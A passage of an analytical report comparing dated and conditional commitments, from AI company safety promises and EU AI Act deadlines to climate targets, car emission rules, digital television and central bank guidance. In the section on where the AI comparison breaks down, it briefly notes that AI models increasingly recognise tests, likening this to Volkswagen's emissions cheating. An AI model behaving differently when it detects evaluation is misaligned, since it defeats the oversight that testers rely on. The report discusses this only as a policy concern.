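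On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His target date would be in November 2027, nearly eleven months after the deadline in the red lines call. He has no power to make countries meet it, but he can embarrass them if they don't.

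Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text has no deadlines or common risk limits. Without a date, nobody can show that a signatory is late, and "where appropriate" lets each signatory decide when testing is needed.

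### Two sets of White House promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect model weights and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. The commitments took effect immediately and had a trigger for ending them, as the companies intended to keep them until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force.

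The commitments do not specify who decides when that trigger is met, whose regulations count, or how many of the issues those regulations must cover. A company could argue that the commitments ended in August 2025, when the EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect, or in January 2026, when California's SB 53 did. It could equally argue that they continue, because the United States still has no federal law covering the same issues. Since the companies never had to announce that the trigger had been met, one of them could stop complying without admitting that it had changed anything.

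The commitments about particular models also had a threshold, applying only to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If that means the frontier of July 2023, the commitments soon covered almost every important new model. If the frontier moves, they cover only a model more powerful than everything already released, so a company could release the world's second-best model without having to test it.

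*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen signatories, including those that joined later, on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent, though companies may have good reasons to keep their security measures secret.

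In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used a compute threshold to decide which developers had to report their safety tests to the government. It also gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks with deadlines in the first year, and the White House announced that they had finished all of them on schedule. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and AGORA's entry for the Executive Office of the President's *EO 14110* now lists it as defunct. He could end the reporting duty alone because it rested on an executive order, whereas repealing a law would have required votes in both houses of Congress.

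Trump obtained new promises on 29 September 2026 with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain, "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not refer to a capability threshold. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

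- monitoring of models during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three

Mascellino's account mentions no deadline for these measures and no capability level at which they become stricter. The accord raises the possibility of eventually turning them into law but sets no condition for doing so. A signatory that still has no outside auditor in 2028 could say it is working on appointing one. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The list is still more specific than the Paris Call, and outsiders can at least ask each company whether it has appointed an auditor.

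### Does a legal date slip less than a voluntary one?

The table sets the main legal dates beside two voluntary promises.

| Promise | First date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | On time, with fines a year later as planned |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 16 months later |
| EU rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months later |
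| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | On time |
| Colorado's AI law | 1 February 2026 | 11 months later, in a narrower form |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2026 | About 9 months later |
| Seoul ministers' work on thresholds | February 2025 | No shared thresholds |
| xAI's finished safety framework | 10 February 2025 | 6 months late |

Legal dates have often slipped, and by longer than xAI's did. But the comparison is unfair to legal dates, because a company can write a framework in weeks, while the EU's high-risk duties affect thousands of organisations and carry large fines. Companies also have more reason to lobby against a date that will cost them money. The table makes the voluntary promises look better than they were, since xAI eventually published a framework but several other Seoul signatories did not.

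The clearest advantage of a legal date is that the duty begins unless the legislature agrees to delay it, whereas a company can ignore a voluntary deadline and carry on as before. Opponents of a legal duty must therefore win a public vote before the deadline. They have done so repeatedly, so companies preparing for the EU's new dates have to guess whether those dates will change again.

Suppose preparing early would cost a company €10 million, all of it wasted if lawmakers postpone and rewrite the rules again. If the company waits and the date holds, rushed work and fines will cost it €30 million. Let p be the chance that the date holds. Waiting is cheaper on average if

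p × 30 < 10

so the company should wait if it thinks the chance is below one in three. Each postponement lowers p and makes waiting more attractive. If enough companies wait, lawmakers will again face an industry that is not ready, which was one of the Commission's reasons for the last delay.

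## What do climate and clean-car deadlines show about slippage?

AI companies have been setting themselves deadlines for only a few years. Climate policy has a much longer record, and enough of its deadlines have passed that we can count how many promises companies kept.

### What happened to 1,041 corporate targets

The best count comes from *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025), which traced 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. It used data from CDP, which surveys companies about their emissions every year, and included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 per cent of a company's direct emissions, or of those from the energy it buys. The average target was a cut of about 24 per cent.

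The researchers counted a target as met if the company reported reaching it, and as failed if the company reported in 2021 that it had fallen short. They classed a target as having disappeared if the company kept answering the survey but stopped mentioning the unmet target before 2021.

| Outcome | Companies | Share | Issued a press release on the result | Received news coverage of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
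| Met | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

Among the 721 companies with reported results, 633, or 88 per cent, succeeded. The true rate was probably lower. Where a vanished target had set a cut in total emissions, the researchers could work out the result from the company's own data, and 63 per cent of those companies would have missed. If that share held for all 320 companies with vanished targets, the success rate across the whole sample would be about 72 per cent.

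The vanished targets are direct evidence that a date does not prevent quiet redefinition. A company doesn't need to reword a target if it can stop mentioning it without anyone noticing. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that when 2020 arrived, the financial statements of Finnair, Finland's national airline, no longer mentioned its target for that year. The airline had replaced it with new targets for 2025 and 2045.

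Some companies dropped a 2020 target because they had adopted a more ambitious one with a later date. That may be better for the climate, but it still replaces a promise that is about to fall due with one due later. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15 per cent of the vanished targets disappeared in 2020. Companies whose targets vanished were more likely to have been behind schedule in earlier years.

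Companies faced almost no penalty for missing their targets. Jiang and colleagues found no significant fall in share prices and, with one minor exception, no significant drop in rating agencies' environmental scores. Yet those scores and the tone of press coverage had improved when companies announced the targets. A company could therefore benefit from a promise years before anyone checked it, and keep the benefit if it failed.

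The researchers found sustainability reports for some of the companies that missed their climate targets, and only a third of those companies had admitted the failure in them. The three companies that got press coverage had all admitted it. Shares in two of them, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, did about 6 and 4 per cent worse than expected in the days around the articles. Two companies are too few to prove anything, but if the effect is real, investors punished companies for being honest. Anthropic took a similar risk when it disclosed that it had finished its tests three days late.

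Targets disappeared more often in countries that require companies to publish environmental information, about a third compared with about a fifth elsewhere. Companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it publicly. Alternatively, companies elsewhere may be claiming false successes that stricter rules would have exposed. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies announce their results on fixed days, as they already do with profits, so that journalists and investors know when to look.

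The count relies on companies' own reports, and companies with 2020 targets tended to have better environmental records than other survey respondents. Both facts suggest that dated climate promises in general did worse than these figures indicate.

### National plans under the Paris Agreement

Countries in the Paris Agreement must submit new climate plans every five years. Their plans for 2035 were due on 10 February 2025, the same day as AI companies' safety frameworks. Carbon Brief's *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges* (2025) counted 13 of the 195 parties on time, while IISD's *15 of 195 Parties to Paris Agreement Meet Deadline* (2025) counted 15. The late countries produce 83 per cent of the world's emissions, according to Carbon Brief.

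Down To Earth's *Only 11% countries have announced updated climate targets* (2025) reports that 21 countries had announced updated targets by May. The total had reached 108 by 9 November, according to the research institute WRI (2025). The annual UN climate summit opened the next day. Most governments that filed late therefore did so in the six months before the summit, where they would otherwise have had to face other governments without a plan. The summit seems to have worked better as a deadline than the official one, which Argus Media notes is not enforceable.

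The AI companies did much better, since nine of the original sixteen signatories had finished frameworks by that day. But a national plan may be harder to finish, because it can affect a whole economy and several ministries may have to agree on it. Filing on time is also a poor guide to whether a government will carry out its plan. The United States filed on time under President Biden, but President Trump began withdrawing from the agreement weeks later.

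### The Clean Air Act of 1970

In 1970 the US Congress used the Clean Air Act to require new cars to emit 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) by 1975, and 90 per cent less nitrogen oxides by 1976. Lawmakers knew the technology did not exist and chose the dates to force carmakers to develop it, according to MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history from a trade body for makers of emission controls. Carmakers called the standards technically impossible, as EBSCO's *Automakers Introduce the Catalytic Converter* recounts.

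They then worked with suppliers such as Corning Glass and Engelhard to improve the catalytic converter, a device that turns exhaust gases into less harmful ones. Meanwhile, they lobbied Congress and went to court for more time. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* describes both efforts. A federal appeals court gave them another year, and Congress eventually extended the deadline to 1981.

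The table compares the limits in the Act with what happened later. *Milestones*, an official timeline of US vehicle rules, lists those limits in grams per mile.

| Pollutant | Limit in the 1970 Act | Original date | Interim limit for 1975 | When the original limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1.5 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 15 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 3.1 | 1994, after Congress set a looser limit in 1977 |

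The interim limits came from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces the law. When it gave carmakers the extra year, it did not let them carry on as before. A 90 per cent cut to 0.41 grams implies a starting level of 4.1, so the interim limit for hydrocarbons was a cut of

1 − 1.5/4.1 ≈ 63 per cent

and the one for carbon monoxide was a cut of about 56 per cent. Carmakers had to deliver well over half of the promised reduction on the original date, and most of them needed converters to do it.

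According to the EPA's history of air pollution rules, new cars with catalytic converters and unleaded petrol were both introduced in 1975. The cars needed unleaded petrol because lead damages converters. Lead in the air fell by 94 per cent between 1980 and 1999, although the agency was also phasing lead out to protect public health. The EPA says its standards directly sparked the development of the converter. It has an obvious interest in that account, but the timing supports it, and carmakers had shown little enthusiasm for pollution controls beforehand. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused them of conspiring to hold back such controls, and they settled without admitting it.

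If the law had used a trigger and taken effect only once the technology was ready, the companies doing much of the research would have had a reason to go slowly. The fixed deadline gave carmakers a reason to start work on the day the law passed, even though it later slipped by five or six years for two pollutants and much longer for the third.

### California's electric-car mandate

California tried the same approach with a harder technology. In 1990 the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator, required that zero-emission vehicles make up 2 per cent of the cars large carmakers produced for sale there in 1998. The share was due to rise to 5 per cent in 2001 and 10 per cent in 2003.

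CARB then weakened the mandate repeatedly. *2003 Zero Emission Vehicle Program Changes* (2004) records that the board dropped the first two steps in 1996 and kept only the 10 per cent requirement for 2003. In 1998 the board gave partial credit for very clean cars that still had engines. In 2000 it voted unanimously to keep the mandate, but CARB's *ARB Maintains Drive to Zero-Emissions* shows that the board also told staff to propose changes because it was worried about supply, demand and cost.

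The next year CARB halved the 2003 requirement to 2 per cent of sales, according to WardsAuto's *California eases electric vehicle mandate, but not enough for automakers* (2001). CARB's *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* (2026) puts the reduced requirement at between 4,450 and 15,450 vehicles and describes the mandate as "upheld, with modifications". Carmakers still sued, and a federal judge blocked the rule in 2002. CARB moved the start to 2005 and gave carmakers the option of building a small number of fuel-cell cars instead.

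Dropping the 1998 and 2001 steps weakened the mandate by removing an early test. A 2 per cent quota would have shown whether carmakers could build electric cars and whether people would buy them. Without it, the whole requirement depended on one distant year, and CARB had less evidence against the claim that 10 per cent was impossible.

The mandate still had some effect. Legal Planet's *California's Electric Car Culture* (2024) says the mandate may have prompted General Motors to build the EV1, a pioneering electric car of the 1990s, although batteries improved more slowly than regulators had expected. Later versions of the rule let Tesla earn money by selling credits to other carmakers. Zero-emission vehicles passed 10 per cent of new car sales in California only in the early 2020s, nearly two decades late. Their share reached 29.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, according to the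 Daily Bruin (2025), though buyers were then hurrying to claim a federal tax credit before it ended. Better batteries, developed largely for phones and laptops, probably contributed at least as much to this growth as the mandate did.

The two American cases differ mostly in what the deadline demanded. A carmaker could fit a catalytic converter to an ordinary car, and the buyer would hardly notice. An electric car needed far better batteries, places to charge and customers who wanted one. Karnofsky similarly said of AI safeguards that public goals work best if they are ambitious but achievable.

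### The end of petrol-car sales in Britain and the EU

In 2017, the UK government first set a date, 2040, for ending sales of new petrol and diesel cars. Boris Johnson moved the date up to 2030, and Rishi Sunak moved it back to 2035 (IT之家, *英国拟放宽零排放汽车强制令，下调2030年电动新车占比目标*, 2026, a Chinese report on a BBC story). The Labour government has since restored the 2030 date for cars that run only on petrol or diesel, and allows sales of new hybrids until 2035.

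Sunak's government delayed the deadline, but it also introduced the legally enforceable part of the policy, which requires electric cars to make up a rising share of each carmaker's sales, from 33 per cent in 2026 to 80 per cent in 2030 and 100 per cent in 2035. A company that misses its target can buy credits from a competitor or pay a fine, originally £15,000, for each car it is short.

In August 2026 the government opened a review of these yearly quotas. Jervis's *ZEV Mandate review confirmed* reported that the 2030 and 2035 end dates would stay. In November, 凤凰网's *电动车卖不动，英国准备认输了* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, said ministers were expected to cut the 2030 quota from 80 to about 60 per cent. Electric cars had made up only 26.6 per cent of sales so far that year. The prime minister replied that there was no decision yet, according to Robinson's *No decision yet on ZEV Mandate electric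 car sales targets relaxation*.

Cutting the 2030 quota from 80 to 60 per cent would double the share of new cars that may still have an engine that year, from 20 to 40 per cent. It would also make the government's 2035 deadline harder to meet, because the quota would then have to rise by 8 percentage points a year instead of 4 to reach 100 per cent.

The Department for Transport's *Zero emission vehicle mandate review* (2026) also publicly asked how to define a car "relying solely" on an engine, more than a year after the government committed to ending sales of such cars. If the definition excludes cars with a small electric motor that only assists the engine, then after 2030 carmakers could still sell cars that most people would call petrol cars.

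The EU has kept its 2035 deadline for new cars but changed what carmakers must achieve by then. In 2023 it agreed that they must cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars by 100 per cent from 2021 levels. In December 2025 the Commission proposed lowering the cut to 90 per cent, with carmakers offsetting the rest. In October 2026 France and Germany reportedly agreed to push for an even weaker rule. Germany would in return support French demands to favour European products in public spending, according to *France and Germany strike deal to further weaken EU combustion engine phaseout* (Amelang, 2026).

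Padeanu's *EU Moves Closer To Keeping Gas Cars Alive After 2035* describes how three of the largest groups in the European Parliament then settled on 87.5 per cent. The Parliament's environment committee backed that figure in November by 48 votes to 30. Euronews' *MEPs back further weakening of 2035 car emissions targets* (2026) called it a "striking political U-turn". A month later, Euronews' *EU moves to water down car emissions rules after Franco-German push* (2026) reported plans to drop the duty to offset the remaining 10 per cent.

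Under an 87.5 per cent target, new cars could emit on average an eighth as much as in 2021. One in eight cars sold could then still have an engine if each of those emitted as much as the 2021 average, or one in four if they were hybrids that officially emit half as much. The committee would also let carmakers use credits for low-carbon steel to compensate for emissions worth up to 7.5 per cent of the 2021 level, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026). That would bring the nominal cut to 95 per cent, but the steel credits would not reduce exhaust emissions.

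| Deadline | What happened to the date | What happened to the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide | 5 to 6 years later | Unchanged in the end |
| California's 1990 mandate | First two steps dropped, then 2003 became 2005 | Cut from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, with other options |
| UK petrol cars | 2040, then 2035, 2030, 2035 and 2030 again | Hybrids allowed until 2035, yearly quotas under review |
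| EU petrol cars | 2035 throughout | 100 per cent, with 87.5 per cent now proposed |

Somebody who tracked only the year would conclude that the EU's deadline had held perfectly.

### Carbon budgets and the Montreal Protocol

Two sets of environmental deadlines have held much better. One is the UK's carbon budgets, which limit the country's total emissions over successive five-year periods. The Climate Change Act of 2008 requires the government to set each budget about twelve years ahead, with Parliament's approval. The independent Climate Change Committee recommends the level and reports on progress every year, and ministers must respond. To change a budget, ministers must first get the committee's advice and then Parliament's approval.

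Under a multi-year emissions budget, a country that emits too much early on must emit less later. Suppose it may emit 500 units over five years, an average of 100 a year. If it emits 110 in each of the first two years, it has 280 left and must average about 93 in the other three. Under a target for a single year, earlier emissions don't count, so a company with a target for 2020 could put off its cuts until 2019 and still meet it.

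Britain met its first three carbon budgets, which ran from 2008 to 2022, partly because of a recession, a pandemic and changes in how officials counted emissions. But the Climate Change Act has also let campaigners enforce the budgets before they fall due. In 2022 and again in 2024, the High Court ruled that the government's plans for meeting later budgets were unlawful, and ministers had to write new ones. OpenAI's promise of computing power had no schedule and no legal force, so nobody could have enforced it this way.

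Ministers have moved the petrol-car date back and forth despite the budgets. The budgets limit total emissions but let the government choose how to cut them, so a delay on cars requires larger cuts elsewhere. Parliament could also repeal the whole system, as the Conservative leader proposed in October 2025.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 did better still, because countries moved its deadlines earlier. It covers chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. At first, developed countries had to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. In 1990 they agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought that forward to 1996, with exemptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers. According to the EPA, the US phase-out of the most damaging chemicals went four to six years faster and cost 30 per cent less than officials had predicted in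 1990.

Supporters credit several features of the treaty. Expert panels review the science and available substitutes at least every four years, and members can then tighten the schedule for a listed chemical without each country ratifying a new treaty. Developing countries had about ten extra years to comply, and a shared fund helped pay their costs. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which made staying out unattractive.

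However, scheduled reviews don't make deadlines earlier by themselves. CARB's regular reviews mostly loosened its mandate because batteries were still poor. By contrast, a handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could profit by selling the replacements. When countries reviewed the Montreal Protocol, they had good news about technology, and the treaty's rules made it easy to respond.

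### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Regulators measure emissions in tonnes or grams per mile, using methods governments have agreed on, and outsiders can often check the results. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Outsiders can't measure an unreleased AI model's capabilities remotely in this way.

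Agreed methods do not rule out cheating. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognise an official emissions test and run the engine more cleanly during it. Researchers had caught the company by measuring exhaust on the road. AI models increasingly recognise tests too, and developers have no equally simple check.

The harm from a missed date can also grow much faster in AI than in climate. If a company emits 100 units a year and is a year late in cutting that to 76, it emits 24 extra units. If AI capability doubles every four months, a safeguard that is a year late has to work on a model eight times as capable. At that rate, capability would double 15 times over the five years by which the hydrocarbon limit slipped, an increase of about 33,000-fold. The Montreal Protocol's four-year reviews would be far too slow for AI, and so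 would a limit set twelve years ahead.

AI has one advantage: only a few companies build the most capable models, so a regulator could watch all of them closely. In that respect, AI looks more like the CFC industry than like the thousands of companies with climate targets.

In 1970, Congress could write an emissions limit of 0.41 grams per mile into law without knowing how carmakers would meet it, because anyone could test whether a finished car complied. Nobody can yet write down an equivalent number for a safe AI model. But a deadline could force progress on narrower goals that outsiders can test, such as how long expert attackers need to break a model's safeguards, and lawmakers could set the required level years before anyone knew how to reach it.

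## What happened when a promise was switched from one form to the other?

Dates and triggers are easiest to compare where a government or central bank kept its aim but changed the form of its promise. The US Congress has twice replaced a trigger with a date, for digital television and for clean-energy tax credits. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, replaced dates with triggers in its promises about interest rates. These comparisons are imperfect because institutions often change a promise when it is already working badly.

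### Digital television

In 1997 Congress passed a law to end analogue television broadcasts by 31 December 2006. Digital signals use less of the airwaves, so the switch would free frequencies for the emergency services and for sale to phone and internet companies. Until the switch, each station could use a second channel for free to broadcast in both formats. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had valued the extra channels at between $11 billion and $70 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service.

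The law also let stations apply to keep their analogue channels after 2006. According to GAO's *Telecommunications* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, a station could get an extension if fewer than 85 per cent of households in its market could receive digital television, if a major network's station there was not yet broadcasting digitally, or if converters for old sets were not generally available. Goldstein (2005), in *Digital Broadcast Television Transition*, wrote that analogue licences would end in December 2006 or when a market reached 85 per cent, "whichever is later". A market that never reached 85 per cent could therefore keep its analogue broadcasts indefinitely.

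The 85 per cent condition was far from being met, and the stations kept both channels in the meantime. Americans owned about 250 million televisions, nearly all of them analogue, and bought 28 million new ones in 2001, of which fewer than 5 per cent were digital. Even if every new set had been digital, replacing 85 per cent of the old ones at that rate would have taken more than seven years. A household needed only one digital set to count, but most had little reason to buy one while there were few digital programmes, and so few people could watch those programmes that networks and cable companies had little incentive to offer more.

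In GAO's survey, 40 per cent of people had never heard of the switch. Witnesses later told Congress that the lack of a firm date made it difficult to raise awareness.

It was also unclear how to tell when a market had reached 85 per cent. Five years after the law passed, the FCC had not decided what counted as a market, how to measure the share, or whether to include cable customers who lacked the equipment to watch digital channels. In 2004 FCC staff proposed counting customers whose cable or satellite company converted the digital signal for their old sets. These companies served roughly 80 to 85 per cent of households, so the plan could have brought many markets close to the threshold without anyone buying a television. Kenneth Ferree, who led the work, expected the plan to end the transition in most markets by 2009, according to Next TV's *Ferree*. Broadcasters strongly opposed it.

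#### The fixed date

Congress abolished the 85 per cent test instead. The 9/11 Commission had called for faster release of frequencies to the emergency services, and lawmakers wanted to use the auction money to reduce the deficit. In February 2006 President Bush signed a law that would end analogue broadcasts by full-power stations on 17 February 2009, regardless of how many households were ready. The law also provided up to $1.5 billion to help people buy converter boxes. Each household could claim two $40 coupons towards boxes expected to cost $50 to $60.

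The government and phone companies gained most from the change. The 2008 auction raised about $19 billion, well above the $12.5 billion budget officials had estimated. The trade publication TWICE reported that electronics companies welcomed the certainty. EU lawmakers later cited certainty as their reason for replacing the AI Act's standards trigger with dates. Broadcasters lost their free second channel, and people with old televisions had to pay whatever the coupons did not cover.

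In January 2009 the coupon programme reached its spending limit and began putting households on a waiting list. President-elect Obama's team asked for a delay. Opponents replied that a new date would confuse viewers after a long publicity campaign and that stations would have to pay to keep analogue transmitters running. Congressional Research Service's *The Transition to Digital Television* records that the House first voted 258 to 168 for the delay, short of the two-thirds majority required under the fast-track procedure. A second attempt succeeded, and Obama signed the delay into law six days before the deadline.

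The new date was 12 June, less than four months later. About 790 stations had already stopped broadcasting in analogue, and the remaining 971 stopped that day. The House Speaker's office had promised a "one-time delay" in *Digital TV Delay Act*, and the date was not moved again.

Surveys suggest that the approaching deadline made people prepare. In the first two weeks of February 2009, the share of households that were completely unready fell from 5.1 to 4.4 per cent. In April and May, after the postponement, it fell by only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points every two weeks. The households still unready by then may have been the hardest to reach, so the delay may explain only part of the slowdown.

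Viewers also fared better under the date than they would have under the condition. Under the 85 per cent rule, stations could have switched off with nearly 16 million households unable to receive some or all broadcast channels. In June 2009 about 2.8 million households were completely unready. The coupons were a major reason, and cheaper televisions also helped. The average price of a digital set fell from more than $3,000 in 1998 to roughly $800 in 2007. But only about half of households owned a digital television at the end of 2007, so on a strict count that excluded cable customers with old sets, the original condition could well have kept analogue broadcasts going for years after 2009.

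### Clean-energy tax credits

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 also used the later of a date and a trigger. It gave tax credits to new power plants that opened from 2025 onward and produced no greenhouse gases. The credits would have begun to phase out after 2032 or after the year in which emissions from US electricity fell to 25 per cent of their 2022 level, whichever came later. Projects that began construction in the following year would still have received the full credit, those begun a year later 75 per cent of it, and those begun the year after that 50 per cent.

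The condition tied the subsidy to the result that lawmakers wanted, but it also made the cost very hard to predict. If emissions fell by 4 per cent a year, reaching a quarter of the 2022 level would take

ln 0.25 / ln 0.96 ≈ 34 years

so the phase-out would not begin until after 2056. If they fell by 10 per cent a year, it would take about 13 years. The government could therefore be paying for the credits for two decades longer than it expected.

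Congress replaced the emissions condition with fixed dates in July 2025, only six months after the credits became available, so the condition had not had time to fail. The reasons were mainly political. Republicans had won control of Congress and the presidency, opposed many of the subsidies and wanted money for tax cuts. Under the new law, wind and solar plants qualify only if construction starts by 4 July 2026 or the plant is running by the end of 2027. Nuclear, geothermal and battery projects can get the full credit if construction starts by the end of 2033, after which the credit shrinks over two years.

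The Treasury saves money under the new law. Developers with projects almost ready to build can still get the credit, but those planning wind and solar farms for the 2030s lose it. The old condition was tied to national emissions figures, which are public and change slowly, so the government could not have met it early by accident. But Congress could abolish that condition as easily as it could have moved a date.

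The new deadline stayed at 4 July 2026, but it soon became harder to meet. Three days after signing the law, President Trump ordered the Treasury to tighten the rules on what counts as starting construction. Developers had been able to qualify by spending 5 per cent of a project's cost, so buying $10 million of panels before the deadline would have been enough for a $200 million solar farm. In August 2025 the Treasury ended that option for all but small solar projects, so most developers had to begin significant physical work instead.

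It is too early to say whether these dates will hold, because the last one for wind and solar is at the end of 2027. Congress repeatedly let an earlier wind credit expire and then revived it, which is not encouraging. Developers rushed to finish projects before each deadline. They installed about 13 gigawatts of wind power in 2012, when the credit was due to expire, and only about 1 gigawatt in 2013, even though Congress renewed it in early January.

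### The Federal Reserve's move from dates to unemployment

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate almost to zero. It could not cut much further, so it tried to reduce the cost of long-term loans by promising that the rate would stay low. Economists call such statements forward guidance. The Minneapolis Fed's *The FOMC's forward guidance since the crisis* lists many of the changes to this guidance, and the table gives the main ones.

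| Statement | How long the rate would stay near zero |
|---|---|
| August 2011 | At least through mid-2013 |
| January 2012 | At least through late 2014 |
| September 2012 | At least through mid-2015 |
| December 2012 | At least as long as unemployment was above 6.5 per cent, if inflation stayed under control |
| December 2013 | Well past the time that unemployment fell below 6.5 per cent |
| March 2014 | A considerable time after the Federal Reserve stopped buying bonds, depending on a wide range of information |

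Between August 2011 and September 2012, the Federal Reserve moved the end date of its low-rate promise back by two years. This didn't break the promise, because it had promised low rates "at least" until each date, whereas an AI company that postponed a safeguard by two years would be breaking its promise. But investors couldn't tell why the date had moved. A later date might mean that the Federal Reserve wanted to do more for the economy, which should encourage companies to invest, or that officials expected a weaker economy, which should discourage them. An economist at Barclays, quoted in *Fed ties rates to joblessness* (2012), hoped that tying the promise to unemployment instead would clear up some of this confusion.

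The threshold followed a proposal by Charles Evans, president of the Chicago Federal Reserve, who had previously suggested 7 per cent. In its December 2012 statement, the Federal Reserve (2012) also required that inflation projected one to two years ahead be no more than 2.5 per cent. Investors could check the unemployment figure themselves, but the inflation test relied on a forecast. *Federal Reserve intensifies effort to improve labour market* (2012) noted that the Federal Reserve would judge itself by its own forecasts, which gave it considerable latitude.

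Federal Reserve officials did not expect unemployment to reach the threshold until 2015, according to The MReport, so the new promise at first implied much the same timing as the old one. But unemployment fell from 7.7 per cent in November 2012 to 6.7 per cent by the March 2014 meeting, when the Federal Reserve dropped the threshold. Janet Yellen, its chair, said in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Yellen's Press Conference* (2014) that the threshold had worked well, but people now wanted to know what would happen after unemployment passed it, and that policy intentions had not changed. Narayana Kocherlakota, the only member to vote against the decision, argued in the Minneapolis Fed's *Statement on Dissenting Vote at March 19, 2014, Meeting* (2014) that the new guidance weakened the Federal Reserve's credibility on inflation and created uncertainty.

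Strictly speaking, the Federal Reserve kept its promise. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Global Economics Monthly* (2014) notes that the Federal Reserve had always insisted that 6.5 per cent unemployment was "a threshold, not a trigger", so crossing it would permit an increase in interest rates without requiring one. Most AI triggers, by contrast, create a burdensome duty when a capability threshold is crossed. The Federal Reserve's promise became easier to keep once the condition was met, because it no longer had to do anything.

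However, the threshold was a worse guide to when rates would rise than the date it replaced. Unemployment fell below 6.5 per cent in April 2014, but the Federal Reserve did not raise rates until December 2015, 20 months later. The abandoned date of mid-2015 was only about six months too early. The date's greater accuracy may have been luck, but it shows that a condition can be less accurate than a forecast when the chosen measure stops tracking what matters.

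The unemployment rate is an imperfect measure because it counts people without jobs only if they are looking for work. Suppose 8 people in a workforce of 100 are unemployed and one of them gives up looking. The rate falls from 8 per cent to 7/99, or about 7.1 per cent, although nobody has found a job. Yellen told reporters that the Federal Reserve had never thought the unemployment rate was enough to describe the labour market. The rate was a useful guide while it was far above the threshold, but its flaws mattered more when it was close.

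### The Bank of England's threshold

The Bank of England had the same trouble sooner. In August 2013 it said it did not intend to raise its interest rate from 0.5 per cent at least until unemployment had fallen to 7 per cent. Unemployment was then 7.8 per cent, and the Bank did not expect it to reach the threshold until mid-2016 (New Statesman, 2013). The Bank also listed three "knockouts" that would cancel the promise: a forecast of inflation at 2.5 per cent or more in 18 to 24 months, a loss of public confidence that inflation would stay under control, and a serious threat to financial stability.

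The Bank did not need any of the knockouts, because unemployment fell to 7.1 per cent in the three months to November 2013. In February 2014 the Bank replaced the threshold with a broader judgement of the economy's unused capacity. Unemployment fell below 7 per cent soon afterwards, more than two years ahead of the forecast. The economy was still too weak for the Bank to want higher rates, partly because companies had hired more people without producing much more per worker. The Bank cut rates once before it first raised them in November 2017.

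The Bank, which had never promised a date, replaced its condition with open-ended guidance, as the Federal Reserve eventually did. Both central banks gained freedom to keep rates low, which helped borrowers, but investors lost a number they could check. The new guidance lasted longer mainly because it was so vague that almost no event could contradict it.

Both central banks rewrote their guidance when unemployment was within 0.2 percentage points of the threshold. Governments publish unemployment figures every month, so anyone could see that the threshold was near and ask why the banks were changing it. Some AI companies have also revised triggers as their models approached them, but most of those triggers depend on private tests.

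### How markets responded to dates and conditions

The Federal Reserve's switch is only one case. *Can More Public Information Raise Uncertainty?* (Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues, 2019) compared guidance from six central banks, using bonds from seven countries between 2000 and 2016. It included only periods when interest rates were at or below 1 per cent.

If investors believe that rates will stay low for two years, economic news should hardly affect the price of a two-year government bond. The researchers therefore measured how far the yield (the return an investor earns on the bond) moved between an hour before and an hour after an official release, such as employment or inflation figures. They compared that movement with the size of the surprise:

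surprise = (published figure − expected figure) / typical error

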